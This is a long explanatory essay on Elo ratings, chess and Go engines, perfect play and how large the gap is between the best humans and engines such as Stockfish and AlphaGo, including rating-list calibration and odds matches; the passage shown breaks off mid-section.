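# The rating gap between the best humans and engines in chess and Go, and what it says about the room above human play

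## What are ratings, engines and perfect play, and what is being asked?

Chess and Go are board games in which two players take turns, with no dice and no hidden information. In chess each side has sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king from which it cannot escape. In Go the players place black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and count territory at the end. Professionals have studied both games for generations. Engines, programs that combine search with an evaluation of positions, now play both games better than any human. The turning point in Go came in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol. The leading chess engines have ratings hundreds of points above the best human's. The meaning of that gap depends on how the rating scale works.

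### Elo ratings

The scale bears the name of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and the average points per game that a player should get is the expected score. For player A with rating Ra against player B with rating Rb, Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives Elo's formula as

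E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −0.25 and E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.640. At 400 points the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 0.909. At 800 points the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or 0.990. The ratio of A's expected score to B's is 10^((Ra − Rb)/400), so it grows tenfold with every further 400 points.

FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table instead of the formula. The table is based on the normal curve that Elo first assumed, and it differs from the formula at large rating gaps.

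| Rating gap | Expected score by the formula | Ratio of the two players' scores | Expected score in the FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 100 to 1 | 1.00 |

After each game, the federation subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant and adds the result to the player's rating. The constant is 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Such a player gains 5 points for beating an equally rated opponent and almost nothing for beating a much weaker one.

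Real results fit the curve less well towards its ends. According to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, the favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, while the formula gives 90.9%. For wider gaps, Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found 199 games from 2022 and early 2023 in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 met opponents below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, while the formula gives at least about 97% because every gap exceeded 600 points. Part of the shortfall may be because the opponents were underrated. Milvang describes a long deflation among weaker players, which the federation corrected only in March 2024, by a rule that raised a rating of 1500 to 1700. Games across such wide gaps are rare, so an expected score at 800 points is largely an extrapolation.

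The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and ratings from two lists are comparable only if enough games link the two pools.

The expected score also does not determine the share of draws. A score of 0.75 can come from three wins for every loss, or from equal numbers of wins and draws with no losses. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what computational difficulty implies for machine intelligence, Gwern uses 2016 figures to calculate that an engine rated 3358 has an expected score of 0.94 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of about 2882. Gwern takes this to mean that the engine would win about 94% of the games, but 88% wins and 12% draws would give the same score. The distinction matters more as play gets stronger, because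 draws become more common. In the 7.7 million tournament games that Milvang analysed, the draw rate rose from 22% where the two players' ratings averaged 1800 to 40% where they averaged 2400.

### How an engine picks a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed the basic design before any program could use it well. The program looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Shannon's illustrative formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The result is an evaluation, an estimate of which side stands better. Chess engines still commonly express evaluations in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns).

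Such a score can be badly wrong on its own. If White captures a queen in the middle of an exchange, White is nine points ahead only until Black recaptures on the next move. Engines deal with this through search, which means working through possible continuations before choosing a move.

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores all nine resulting positions. Black can be expected to choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's example those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, and the program plays the move worth +1. A deeper search scores only the positions at the end of the search, then works backward, taking the lowest score when it is Black's turn and the highest when it is White's.

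The amount of search is measured in nodes, the positions an engine visits, or in Go usually in playouts, which are simulated continuations. A neural network can now evaluate positions in place of a hand-written formula. The network in KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go engine, takes in the whole board and estimates the chance of winning and the margin in points. A policy network, which proposes moves without search, helps such an engine spend its playouts on plausible continuations. Search and evaluation can partly substitute for each other, so an engine with a better evaluation needs less search to play equally well.

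### Refined human heuristics

Human players similarly calculate some variations and judge the positions where they stop calculating. They use refined heuristics both for that judgement and for choosing which moves to calculate. These heuristics are the opening theory, patterns and positional judgement that professionals have built up over generations.

Much chess knowledge is passed on as maxims, such as that rooks belong on open files, that doubled and isolated pawns are weak, or that an exposed king is a liability until the endgame. Shannon observed that most of these maxims are assertions about how to evaluate positions. They generalise from many games and hold statistically, but probably all have counterexamples. Go also has proverbs, as well as joseki, which are worked-out sequences that play much the same role as named openings in chess. Some joseki are so intricate that competitive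 players still make mistakes in them after years of study.

Nate Morse, a Go teacher, described how strong players judge a position in a 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz. A strong player counts the settled territory, up to about sixty points for each side, and then estimates what the unsettled parts of the board will yield. The player might conclude that Black needs thirty more points from his influence in the centre and can probably make them. This is evaluation in the same sense as an engine's, though a person does it during a timed game.

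Players who use heuristics like these still have to calculate. In Go, for example, they have to read out a ladder, the simplest kind of chase, stone by stone. The heuristics are also no longer purely human, because professionals now study with engines and memorise some of the engines' moves. But a large and highly motivated profession developed the core of these heuristics mostly without machine help, so that core is a good example of how far people can get on a hard problem through experience.

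### Perfect play

Every chess position also has a true result, however anyone evaluates it. In *On Zermelo's theorem*, Amir and Evstigneev (2017) give the classical statement that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. They extend it to all two-player games of complete information with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. Go belongs to this class if its rules prevent endless repetition.

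The easiest proof works backwards from finished games, whose results are known. One move earlier, the position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a win, lost if every move leads to a loss, and drawn otherwise. Repeating this step enough times reaches the opening position.

The theorem is named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that he did not use the backward argument and cared more about how many moves a forced win can take. They credit László Kalmár, writing in the late 1920s, with the clear threefold statement that textbooks now attribute to Zermelo.

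Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Shannon imagined two perfect players drawing for colours and looking at the pieces for a moment, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw. The theorem guarantees that one of these outcomes is correct but gives no practical way to find out which. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, Shannon estimated that there were some 10^120 variations. He calculated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move (his own numbers give closer to 10^106). Listing every position was equally impractical, since he estimated that there were roughly 10^43.

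The backward method works for small endings. Tablebases, which list the true result of every position with few pieces, now cover chess with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The true result of the full game is still unknown, though Shannon supposed from the evidence of master games that it is a draw.

In Go, the result of perfect play is naturally expressed as a margin, the number of points by which the first player wins if neither side errs. This margin is also unknown, but without compensation for the second player, the first player can at least draw, because Go allows passing. If the second player could force a win from the empty board, the first player could pass, effectively become the second player, and use the same strategy.

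### Odds, komi and handicap stones

Players have long used handicaps to make up for unequal strength. In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. Shannon's piece values give a rough idea of the size of the handicap, with a knight worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

In Go, Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi, even when the players are equally strong. Morse told Lantz that komi began at around 3.5 points and rose in stages as players learned what the first move was worth. He puts the fair value today at about 7.5. The half point only prevents ties. The fair value under perfect play must be a whole number, and the mathematics education site NRICH explains a komi of 6.5 as a belief that this number is either 6 or 7.

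Handicap stones are stones the weaker player has on the board before the stronger side's first move. Their value in points follows roughly from komi. If moving first is worth about 7 points, a player who passes on the first move goes from 7 ahead to 7 behind, a loss of about 14. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum discussion of KataGo's output, puts the loss at 13 to 15 points. In *KataGo*, another discussion on the forum, the Go player Bill Spight recalls getting a similar figure, about 13¾ points a stone, from his 1976 statistics on handicap games between professionals. Professionals had traditionally said 10. In a later exchange, quoted by gennan in *Fun with sanrensei*, Spight adds that the relation between stones and points was surprisingly linear up to nine stones.

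The usual two-stone handicap is worth less than two full stones. White still moves next, so Black's extra tempo amounts to about one and a half passes, and komi drops to half a point. At 14 points a stone, that would be about 21 points, while Morse puts it at 18 to 18.5, so the rule of thumb is accurate only to within a few points.

### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the best human play and a stronger reference. The reference may be the best engine or perfect play, so it has to be named each time.

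The distance to the best engine can be measured by having humans play engines, with odds in chess or handicap stones in Go if necessary, and it changes whenever a stronger program is released. The distance to perfect play doesn't depend on which engines exist, but nobody can measure it directly for the full games because there is no perfect player to test against. An engine's evaluation is only a substitute for perfect play, so a critic who relies on one to mark a grandmaster's move as an error is measuring the distance to the engine.

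Results against engines give some information about the distance to perfect play. If the starting position in chess is a draw, then every game a human loses contains at least one human move that turned a drawn position into a lost one. A long run of losses therefore proves that humans fall short of perfect play, but it does not show how far the engine falls short. In the interview with Lantz, Morse guesses that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play. If he is right, engines have already covered most of the room above humans in Go; if he is wrong by several stones, they have covered only part of it. Their measured lead over humans would be the same in both cases.

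Perfect play also does not necessarily rank above engines on every scale. In chess it is defined only by whether a position is won, drawn or lost, so in a drawn position a perfect player may choose any move that keeps the draw, including one that makes the game easy for the opponent. An engine that sets difficult problems could well score more points against grandmasters than such a player would. Morse adds a similar caveat for Go, noting that the perfect player in his comparison does not know what KataGo will get wrong.

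These distinctions bear on a dispute about how much greater intelligence would help with hard problems. Mathematicians have proved that chess and Go, generalised to boards of any size, are intractable, meaning that no method of perfect play can keep its running time within a polynomial in the size of the board. Some writers conclude from results of this type that greater intelligence would gain little on hard problems, since every solver faces the same limit. Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold as saying that people who work on computationally hard problems need never worry about running out of work, and replies that chess and Go are hard in just this way and "have already fallen". Whether that reply succeeds depends on how large the headroom is by either reference, and on what a theorem about ever larger boards implies for one board of fixed size. Do these games show that a problem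 can be intractable in general and still leave much room above the best humans?

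## How far above the best humans are engines rated, and is the figure sound?

### Matches at even terms

Between 1996 and 2017, the best humans played engines without odds or handicap stones. If the engine scored S points in such a match and the human scored T, Elo's formula gives a rating gap of 400 × log10(S/T).

| Match | Score, engine first | Rating gap from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5–2.5 | 58 |
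| Hydra against Michael Adams, 2005 | 5.5–0.5 | 417 |
| Deep Fritz against Vladimir Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 120 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 241 |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | no finite value |

IBM's Deep Blue was the first machine to win a match against a reigning world chess champion, Kasparov, who had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. For some years afterwards, the best players and machines were about level. In a reply to Kaufman in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Vincent Lejeune lists two drawn matches against versions of the commercial program Fritz, 4–4 with Kramnik in 2002 and 2–2 with Kasparov in 2003. Hydra, which ran on purpose-built hardware, then played six games against Adams, one of the strongest grandmasters of the time, and won five and drew one. Kramnik later lost to Deep Fritz while he was world champion, and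 Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo while he was the top-ranked Go player.

Matches this short give only a rough estimate of the rating gap. In his second game against Deep Fritz, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move. If he had drawn that game, the score would have been 3.5–2.5 and the estimated gap 58 points instead of 120. A score of 3–0 sets no upper limit on the gap, because any sufficiently large gap would make that score likely.

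No reigning world champion has played a leading chess engine in a serious match on even terms since 2006, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after its match with Ke Jie. Ratings of later engines are therefore based on games between engines, although odds matches have since provided another link to human strength. Earlier designers of chess machines faced a similar problem. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that they had to forecast their machines' strength on the human scale because there were so few chances to play top humans.

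### The chess ratings side by side

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating on record, 2882, in 2014. He is rated 2804 on the FIDE list for December 2026, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura both at 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Carlsen was rated 2840 in May (*Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*, 2026), so the top human rating can change by tens of points in a few months.

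Engine ratings usually come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer group that runs engines against one another and publishes several lists. CCRL (2026) ranks Stockfish 17.1, a free, open-source engine, first on its blitz list for standard chess of 16 May 2026. Running on eight processors, it had a rating of 3792, plus or minus 10. That is 910 points above Carlsen's peak rating and 988 above his latest. With a gap of 910, Carlsen would be expected to score about half a point in a hundred games under Elo's formula.

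A larger number comes from CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 shuffled arrangements. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (Banks) lists Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February 2026. By September, additional games had lowered the unchanged program's rating to 4093. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Reckless, another open-source engine, ahead of it at 4101. Their margins of error overlap, so the order of the two engines is uncertain.

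CCRL was only starting to test Stockfish 19 at that point, so the project's own figures are the first guide to its strength. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, and up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17. The stated gains from version 17 to version 19 therefore come to at most 90 points. This total already includes whatever Stockfish 17.1 contributed, a stated gain of up to 20 points over its predecessor, because it came out between versions 17 and 18.

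### The AlphaGo ratings

The best-known engine ratings for Go are DeepMind's own. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated four versions of AlphaGo. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had 3144 points, and the version that beat Lee Sedol had 3739. AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie, had 4858. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had 5185.

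The human figures come from goratings.org, where Rémi Coulom, a computer Go researcher, rates professionals from their game results. The leading players had around 3600 points at the time of the AlphaGo matches. In recent years Shin Jinseo of South Korea has been top, with a little over 3800. Simply subtracting the human ratings from AlphaGo Zero's would put it well over a thousand points above any human.

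The two scales are connected because DeepMind originally used Fan Hui's human rating, 2908, as its reference point. For the 2017 ratings it also included the results of the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, since games among AlphaGo versions alone would have made the ratings unrealistically high. But those matches provide only ten games, all played by the two weakest versions. AlphaGo Master's lead of 1,119 points over the version that beat Lee Sedol comes from games between programs at five seconds a move. That gap implies an expected score of more than 600 to 1, which no tournament of ordinary length can measure directly.

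Master's results against people are consistent with a very large rating gap but do not establish one. It won 60 fast online games against professionals around the new year of 2017 and then all three games against Ke Jie. If the games were independent and the opponents about equally strong, 63 wins without a loss would show with 95% confidence that its winning chance was at least 95.4%, which corresponds to a gap of at least about 525 points. A gap of 1,200 points would also fit that record. The goratings and DeepMind scales are roughly comparable near the level of Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Above that level, both scales rate the engines higher than the best humans, but the size of the gap depends on games in which no human played.

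### How the engine lists were tied to human ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials) started the oldest of the established engine lists. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, it began testing dedicated chess computers in the 1980s, when such machines still regularly played people. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engines Rybka and Komodo, lists ratings for four of these machines, each based on 48 official tournament games against people. The ratings ranged from 2018 for the Novag Super Constellation to 2325 for the Fidelity Mach III on the American scale, and he subtracts about 100 points to convert them to FIDE ratings. The same machines were on the SSDF list, so they can be used to compare its ratings with human ones.

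SSDF also adjusted its list directly to match human ratings. John Kominek, in *Real engine ELO*, quotes the record of its early calibrations. The association lowered the whole list by 49 and then 23 points in 1985, by 17 to 22 in 1986, by 3 in 1987 and by 18 in 1988, a total of at least 110 points in four years. Another participant says that ratings from games between computers always inflate, at slow time limits as well as in blitz.

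The CCRL rating list dates from 2005, about when humans stopped being competitive with engines. All its games are between engines, so the overall level of its ratings is a convention, and checking it requires later results against humans.

The match between Kramnik and Deep Fritz allows one such check. Kramnik was rated about 2750, so Deep Fritz's 4–2 win gives it a performance rating of about 2870. In the 2020 discussion, Lejeune gave the program's rating as 2830 on CCRL's list and 2659 on that of CEGT, a similar group. On this evidence, CCRL's ratings were roughly right for an engine of that strength.

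CCRL ratings match human ratings less well for weaker engines. Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, points out in the same discussion that Rebel Century drew a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714, but CCRL gave the program 2543. If this match and Deep Fritz's both measured strength accurately, the two programs were 287 points apart on the CCRL list but only about 156 apart on the human scale. Ten games are too few for a precise conversion, but they raise the possibility that the engine scale is stretched relative to the human one as well as shifted.

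Kaufman had been saying this since about 1990. Replying to Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, he recalls advising people to multiply rating differences on engine lists by 0.75. In his main piece of evidence, Komodo was about 300 points stronger than the earlier Rybka versions on the engine lists, while its results in handicap matches with grandmasters were only about 200 points better. Laskos, a regular contributor to the computer chess forum, had reached a similar rule:

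FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

The CCRL and human rating scales match at 2800 and diverge above and below it. An engine rated 3800 on the CCRL scale would be rated 3500 on the human scale, and one rated 1800 would be rated 2100.

Kaufman suggests that opening choice may be the main reason for the difference. On the engine lists, opening moves come from a randomised collection, but a human who expects to lose can steer towards a drawish opening. Ratings from outside FIDE chess also give some support for a difference. Computer Chess Index (2026) put engines from its own list on Lichess and found that one point on its list corresponded to about 0.55 Lichess points, though its developers warn that the two scales are not directly comparable. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, Kaufman (2022) found an extreme case at the bottom of the scale, an engine with 1009 points on CCRL's blitz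 list and a stated Lichess rating of 2050, but he was unsure whether to believe it.

### How draws shrink a gap

Most games between the top-rated engines end in draws, which pull scores towards 50% and ratings towards each other. If a stronger engine wins three games for every one it loses, its rating lead still depends heavily on how many games are drawn.

| Share of games drawn | Stronger engine's score | Rating gap |
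|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0% | 191 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 75% | 56.3% | 44 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |

The engine wins the same share of decisive games in every row. On CCRL's blitz list, the ten leading engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games, while engines rated near 2500 drew about a quarter. A 100-point lead near the top of the list therefore means winning a much larger share of decisive games than a 100-point lead lower down.

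CCRL fits its ratings with BayesElo, a program with a setting D for how common draws are. A player d points stronger than the opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − d)/400)) and loses with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D + d)/400)), and the remaining games are draws. With D at 192, equal opponents draw about half their games, and with BayesElo's default of 97.3 they draw about 27%. No single value of D fits both the top and the bottom of the list, as Kaufman points out in *CCRL question re bayeselo* (2024). He recommends 192 for ratings above about 2700 and prefers Ordo, a rival program, for a list that has to be accurate over its whole range.

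The choice of rating program can change the measured gap between a strong amateur and a top engine by more than 200 points, even if every engine plays the same. According to Kaufman, the CCRL and CEGT lists agreed around 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for most engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributes the difference to one group using BayesElo and the other using Ordo.

### Openings, variants and thinking time

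Testers can reduce the number of draws through their choice of openings. Under its testing conditions, CCRL uses the same general opening books for all the engines in a match, with lines of up to 12 moves. When Barua (2024) complained about the list in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, replied that balanced openings lead to many draws between the top engines and compress their ratings. He added that another list uses openings that strongly favour one side.

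Unbalanced openings widen the gaps because they start the game close to the border between a draw and a win. Each engine plays each opening once with White and once with Black. If White's advantage is barely enough to win, the stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black. From a balanced opening, the same two engines might draw both games. Pohl's *CCRL Chess324 xxl Ratinglist* describes a CCRL list built on unbalanced openings. In Chess324, the kings and rooks start on their usual squares and the other pieces are shuffled. In October 2023, 53.2% of the games on that list were draws, 42.1% were wins for White and only 4.7% were wins for Black.

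Three engines that CCRL tested in the same versions on several lists show the combined effect of variant and openings.

| Engine | Standard blitz, May 2026 | Chess324, September 2026 | Fischer Random, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 3766 | 3822 | 4101 |
| Clover 9.1 | 3734 | 3747 | 4030 |
| Halogen 16 | 3728 | 3708 | 3895 |
| Reckless ahead of Halogen by | 38 | 114 | 206 |

Reckless is rated 335 points higher in Fischer Random than in standard chess. The three lists are separate pools, so this difference has no meaning by itself, and Stockfish 18's February rating of 4103 cannot be compared with Carlsen's rating in standard chess. Adding a constant to every rating would not convert one list into another either, because the gaps between engines also differ. Reckless leads Halogen by 38 points in standard chess but by 206 in Fischer Random, probably because shuffled positions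 lead to fewer draws and give engines more chances to go wrong early.

Ratings also depend on thinking time. The CCRL blitz list allows two minutes for the game plus one second a move, adjusted to a desktop processor from 2013, while SSDF gives its programs about three minutes a move. Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0, an engine that runs a large neural network on a graphics card, was rated 3610 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the first program on that list to pass 3600. The same version is rated 3703 on the CCRL blitz list. The network and the hardware also differed, so thinking time accounts for only part of the 93-point difference. But more time tends to narrow the rating gaps between engines, because the weaker engine finds more of the moves that save a draw.

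Thinking time has a second effect on the comparison with humans, in the opposite direction. FIDE's classical ratings come from games that last several hours. An engine with hours to think on modern hardware would be stronger than the same engine in a blitz test on the equivalent of a 2013 desktop. The Stockfish team says its program can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Faster hardware would increase the engine's real lead over a grandmaster, but would change its rating much less on a list where all the opponents get the same hardware.

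Even between engines, there is no clear standard for equal conditions. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a dispute broke out because Leela had a graphics card worth about a thousand euros while Stockfish, according to one engine developer, ran on a small fraction of the main processor. Schröder doubted that people would ever agree on a fair match between the two kinds of hardware. An engine's rating applies to a program running on a particular machine at a particular time limit.

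### Gains against an older version

Stockfish's release figures measure each new version against an older one. Version 18's gain of 46 points corresponds to a score of 56.6%. The team also states that it won four times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. Both figures can be true if most pairs were tied. If every decided pair ended 1.5–0.5, version 18 won about 35% of the pairs, lost 9% and tied the other 56%.

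Such a gain may differ against other opponents. Two successive versions of an engine share most of their search and much of their evaluation, so they usually reach similar conclusions. When they disagree, the newer version is often right about whatever its developers have just improved, and that one improvement can account for a large share of the decisive games. An unrelated engine has different weaknesses, so the improvement may matter less or more against it.

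In tests on Schröder's list, the rating differences between engines did not add up. Stockfish 18 scored 63.8% in 27,000 games against nine other engines, which put it 28 points above Stockfish 17.1. Leela had earlier scored 55.8% in 3,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, a lead of about 41 points. Together, these results imply that Leela should lead Stockfish 18 by about 13 points and score nearly 52% against it. Instead, Stockfish 18 won their match by 1520 to 1480, which puts it about 5 points ahead. The upgrade from 17.1 to 18 was therefore worth 28 points against the nine engines and about 45 against Leela. With 3,000 games in each Leela match, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

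Although Leela had just lost that match to Stockfish 18, it was still rated slightly higher afterwards, 3810 to 3806. A rating summarises results against all of an engine's opponents, and Leela's included its large win over the older Stockfish. These discrepancies are small, but comparing Carlsen with a modern engine takes many such steps, and a bias always in the same direction would add up.

### Do strengths add up?

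Elo's formula assumes that rating gaps add up. If A outscores B by ten to one, and B outscores C by ten to one, the formula predicts that A would outscore C by a hundred to one, even if A and C never meet. The long chain of comparisons from grandmasters through the engines of 2006 to those of 2026 depends on this assumption.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, distinguish this assumption from the weaker one that a game is transitive. In a transitive game, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, but transitivity doesn't specify how often. They show that Elo can fail even in simple games of this type. For example, suppose A scores 60% against both B and C, while B scores 99% against C. A is the best player because A usually beats both of the others. But if each pair plays equally often, B collects 1.39 points for every 1.20 that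 A collects, and Elo ratings fitted to these results put B on top because B beats C so heavily, even though B usually loses to A.

Their alternative gives each player i two numbers, a skill u and a consistency v. The chance that player i beats player j depends on

u_i × v_j − u_j × v_i

passed through the S-shaped curve that Elo also uses. When every v equals 1, the expression reduces to the difference of two ratings and the model is Elo's. When the v values are positive but unequal, players still have a clear order, given by the ratio u/v, but the gaps no longer add up. Two players of higher consistency turn the same difference in that ratio into a more lopsided score.

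This plausibly describes what happens between humans and engines. The stretch that Kaufman and Laskos found would appear if a slightly stronger engine exploited its superiority more reliably against another engine than against a human, who can head for drawish positions. The ratings would then put the players in the right order but misstate the distances between them.

A more serious failure would be a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the players would then have no consistent order of strength. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games of skill have both an order and cycles. They picture a game as an upright spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where all strategies lose, and narrow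 again near perfect play. It is wide in the middle, where strategies of similar strength can beat one another in cycles. They proved that a broad class of games has this structure and examined nine games for it, including tic-tac-toe, Go on a 3-by-3 board and matches between programs that play the video game StarCraft II.

If chess and Go have this shape, cycles should be most common among players of similar strength. A cycle among Leela and two versions of Stockfish would not be very surprising. A cycle among Carlsen, an engine from 2006 and an engine from 2026 would have to span most of the spinning top's height. The theory does not rule this out, because it describes how common cycles are at each level and does not guarantee individual results. But to doubt that modern engines are stronger than the best humans, someone would need to find a human who does better against Stockfish than Kramnik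 did against Deep Fritz, and no such player has appeared.

### What remains of the gap

The problems with draws, openings and anchoring don't change the order of the players, which is based on match results. Engines beat the world champion in chess and the top-ranked player in Go, and later engines beat their predecessors by wide margins.

The size of the gap is much less certain. The CCRL and FIDE scales roughly met at 2800, and the following table converts Stockfish 17.1's CCRL rating of 3792 to the FIDE scale using different exchange rates above that point. Laskos generally used a rate of 0.70, but nimh, whose comparison of the two scales had started the argument, persuaded him that it might be only 0.40 to 0.50 for top engines.

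| FIDE points per CCRL point above 2800 | Stockfish 17.1 on the human scale | Lead over Carlsen's peak | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3792 | 910 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 3494 | 612 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 3296 | 414 | 8.4 |
| 0.40 | 3197 | 315 | 14.0 |

These conversions date from 2016 and concern a slower CCRL list, so they give only a rough idea. nimh's estimate was even lower, with a curve that converted 3600 CCRL points to 3130 FIDE points. The curve implied that a hundred points at the top of the engine lists would be worth only about a dozen among humans, which Kaufman called absurd. Laskos thought there were too few data points to justify any extrapolation, an objection that also applies to his own straight line.

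Games against humans make the lowest figures hard to believe. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then rated near 2600, played eight games against Rybka at tournament time limits, all with White, and managed two draws. Kaufman estimates from these games that Rybka would have been rated nearly 3000 on the FIDE scale. Komodo's results against grandmasters were 200 points better, which puts a leading engine at about 3200 in 2016. At a rate of 0.40, Stockfish 17.1 would be no stronger than that in 2026, even though new versions kept beating old ones throughout the decade.

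The evidence from games against humans is thin too. Benjamin's match was short, and Kaufman had prepared Rybka's openings to avoid easy draws. Kaufman thought Benjamin might have drawn several games if Rybka had used a standard set of openings, and that Carlsen could make some draws with White against Komodo. He expected Carlsen to draw only rarely against openings suitably chosen to avoid draws. A lead of 400 to 700 points over the best human fits these results better than one of 900 or more, but nobody has tested it in an even match between a current engine and a current champion. Carlsen would score about nine points in a hundred games if the lead were 400, and fewer than two if it were 700.

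## How much material can a chess engine give away to a grandmaster?

Games without odds are a poor measure of an engine's lead when a champion scores only one or two points in a hundred games. If the true gap is about 800 rating points, the champion could easily win three games in a hundred or none, and three wins would suggest a gap of only about 600. Odds bring the score closer to 50%, where each rating point changes the expected score about 25 times as much as it does near 1%. A match of ten or twenty games can then show roughly whether a handicap is too big or too small. Handicap stones serve the same purpose in Go.

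### From pawn odds to knight odds

Engines began giving odds to grandmasters soon after even matches became one-sided. The handicap was usually a pawn or two, or the exchange (a rook for a bishop or knight). According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Benjamin played odds matches against Rybka in 2007 and 2008 and against Komodo in 2017. Nakamura later took two-pawn odds from Komodo Dragon, Komodo's successor. Kaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, recalls that Nakamura lost his composure after a bad start.

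A full knight was still too much for the engines to give. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four knight-odds matches played at 15+10 (fifteen minutes for each player plus ten seconds a move). David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in April 2020. Komodo Dragon then lost 6–3 to Anthony Wirig in 2021 and 4–2 to both Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold in January 2022. The four grandmasters scored 19 points out of 27, or 70%, and none was close to the top of the world rankings.

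Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced a version of Leela that anyone could challenge to knight-odds games on Lichess. Within about a year, elite grandmasters were losing to it heavily in fast games. The improvement came mostly from changes in how the engine chose moves when behind, and much less from greater strength in even games.

### How the Leela odds bots choose moves

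An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. When the engine is a knight down, every move loses against best play, so the search does little to favor complicated positions over simple ones. That choice matters a great deal against a person, who is more likely to make a mistake in a complicated position.

Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, discusses a position from a game played by the Soviet program Kaissa. Black is in check, and the main options are to block with a rook, which White captures, or to move the king, which allows a forced checkmate that begins with a queen sacrifice. Normal engines give up the rook because a quick mate gets the worst possible evaluation. Kaufman prefers the king move because even a grandmaster might miss the mate, whereas giving up the rook amounts to resigning. He argues that if two moves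 both lose against perfect play, the better one is the one with the higher expected score against the actual opponent. Uri Blass, another participant, tested the position on Komodo Dragon, which gave up the rook.

Leela's developers used three methods to make the engine choose moves by this standard.

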